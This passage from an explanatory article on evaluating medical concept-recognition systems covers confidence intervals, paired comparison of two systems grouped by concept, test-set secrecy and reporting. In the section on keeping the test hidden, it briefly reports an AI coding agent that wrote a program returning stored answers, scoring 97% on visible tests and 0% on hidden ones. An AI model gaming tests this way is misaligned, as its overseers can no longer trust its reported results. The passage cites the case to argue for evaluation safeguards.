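Resampling is unreliable when there are very few groups. With 10 templates, Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that intervals can also be unreliable for small samples of independent items. If a system gets 12 of 12 unseen items right, both the usual formula and resampling give an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs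 from about 76% to 100%. For grouped items and for F1, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals.

### A lead of seven points that isn't significant

A rival's system gets 200 of the 300 unseen mentions right, compared with 180 for the company's. Its lead is 6.7 points. Both systems answered the same mentions, so the evaluators can compare them item by item:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
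| **Company right** | 160 | 20 |
| **Company wrong** | 40 | 80 |

Only the 60 mentions on which the systems differ say anything about which is better. A paired comparison uses this and removes the noise from mentions that are easy or hard for both. Miller gives formulas for each way of calculating the interval:

| Method | 95% interval for the rival's lead |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, treating mentions as independent | −1.0 to 14.4 points |
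| Paired, treating mentions as independent | 1.7 to 11.7 points |
| Paired, grouped by concept | −4.5 to 17.9 points |

The paired interval for the rival's lead excludes zero when calculated over individual mentions, but includes zero once the evaluators group the mentions by concept. The 300 mentions cover 60 concepts with five mentions each, and the 60 disagreements come from 12 of those concepts. The rival gets all five mentions right on eight concepts where the company gets none, and the reverse happens on four. Twelve tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as eight to four 39% of the time.

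The rival could be almost 18 points better, so the two systems aren't necessarily equal. To find out, the evaluators need more concepts rather than more mentions of the same ones. In Qiu's maths data, where ρ was 0.74, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Existing software can make such comparisons. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) works from a table of per-item results. Publishing that table lets others regroup the results or compare a new system with an old one.

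### Keeping the test hidden from the builder

All these calculations assume that the test answers did not influence the system. A developer who can see the errors can add the missing names to the dictionary, which turns unseen mentions into seen ones. A developer who sees only the total score can still try many versions and keep the one that scores highest, which partly selects for luck.

AI agents that write and revise software make this separation more urgent because they can try far more versions than a person can, and may choose the easiest way to get a high score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program one agent wrote to return stored answers scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

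Telling developers not to look at the answers is weak protection, so the test notes and their labels should be on a machine that neither the developers nor their agents can access, and the number of submissions should be capped. The seven steps also leak information about the test notes, because developers can use the breakdown by group to decide what to patch. To limit this, the evaluators can run the diagnostic steps on one half of the held-out notes and keep the other half for a single final score.

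### What to report

The full procedure takes time, but any paper or product description can include the basic results. For the invented system, they would be:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of test mentions seen in training | 70% (700 of 1,000) |
| Lookup baseline | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on seen mentions | 96% (672 of 700) |
| Accuracy on unseen mentions | 60% (180 of 300, covering 60 concepts; 95% interval 49% to 71%) |
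| Sources of every dictionary and prompt example | Dictionary: annotations from the 400 training notes. Candidate list: SNOMED CT names, plus the same annotations. Prompt: eight sentences retrieved from the training notes |
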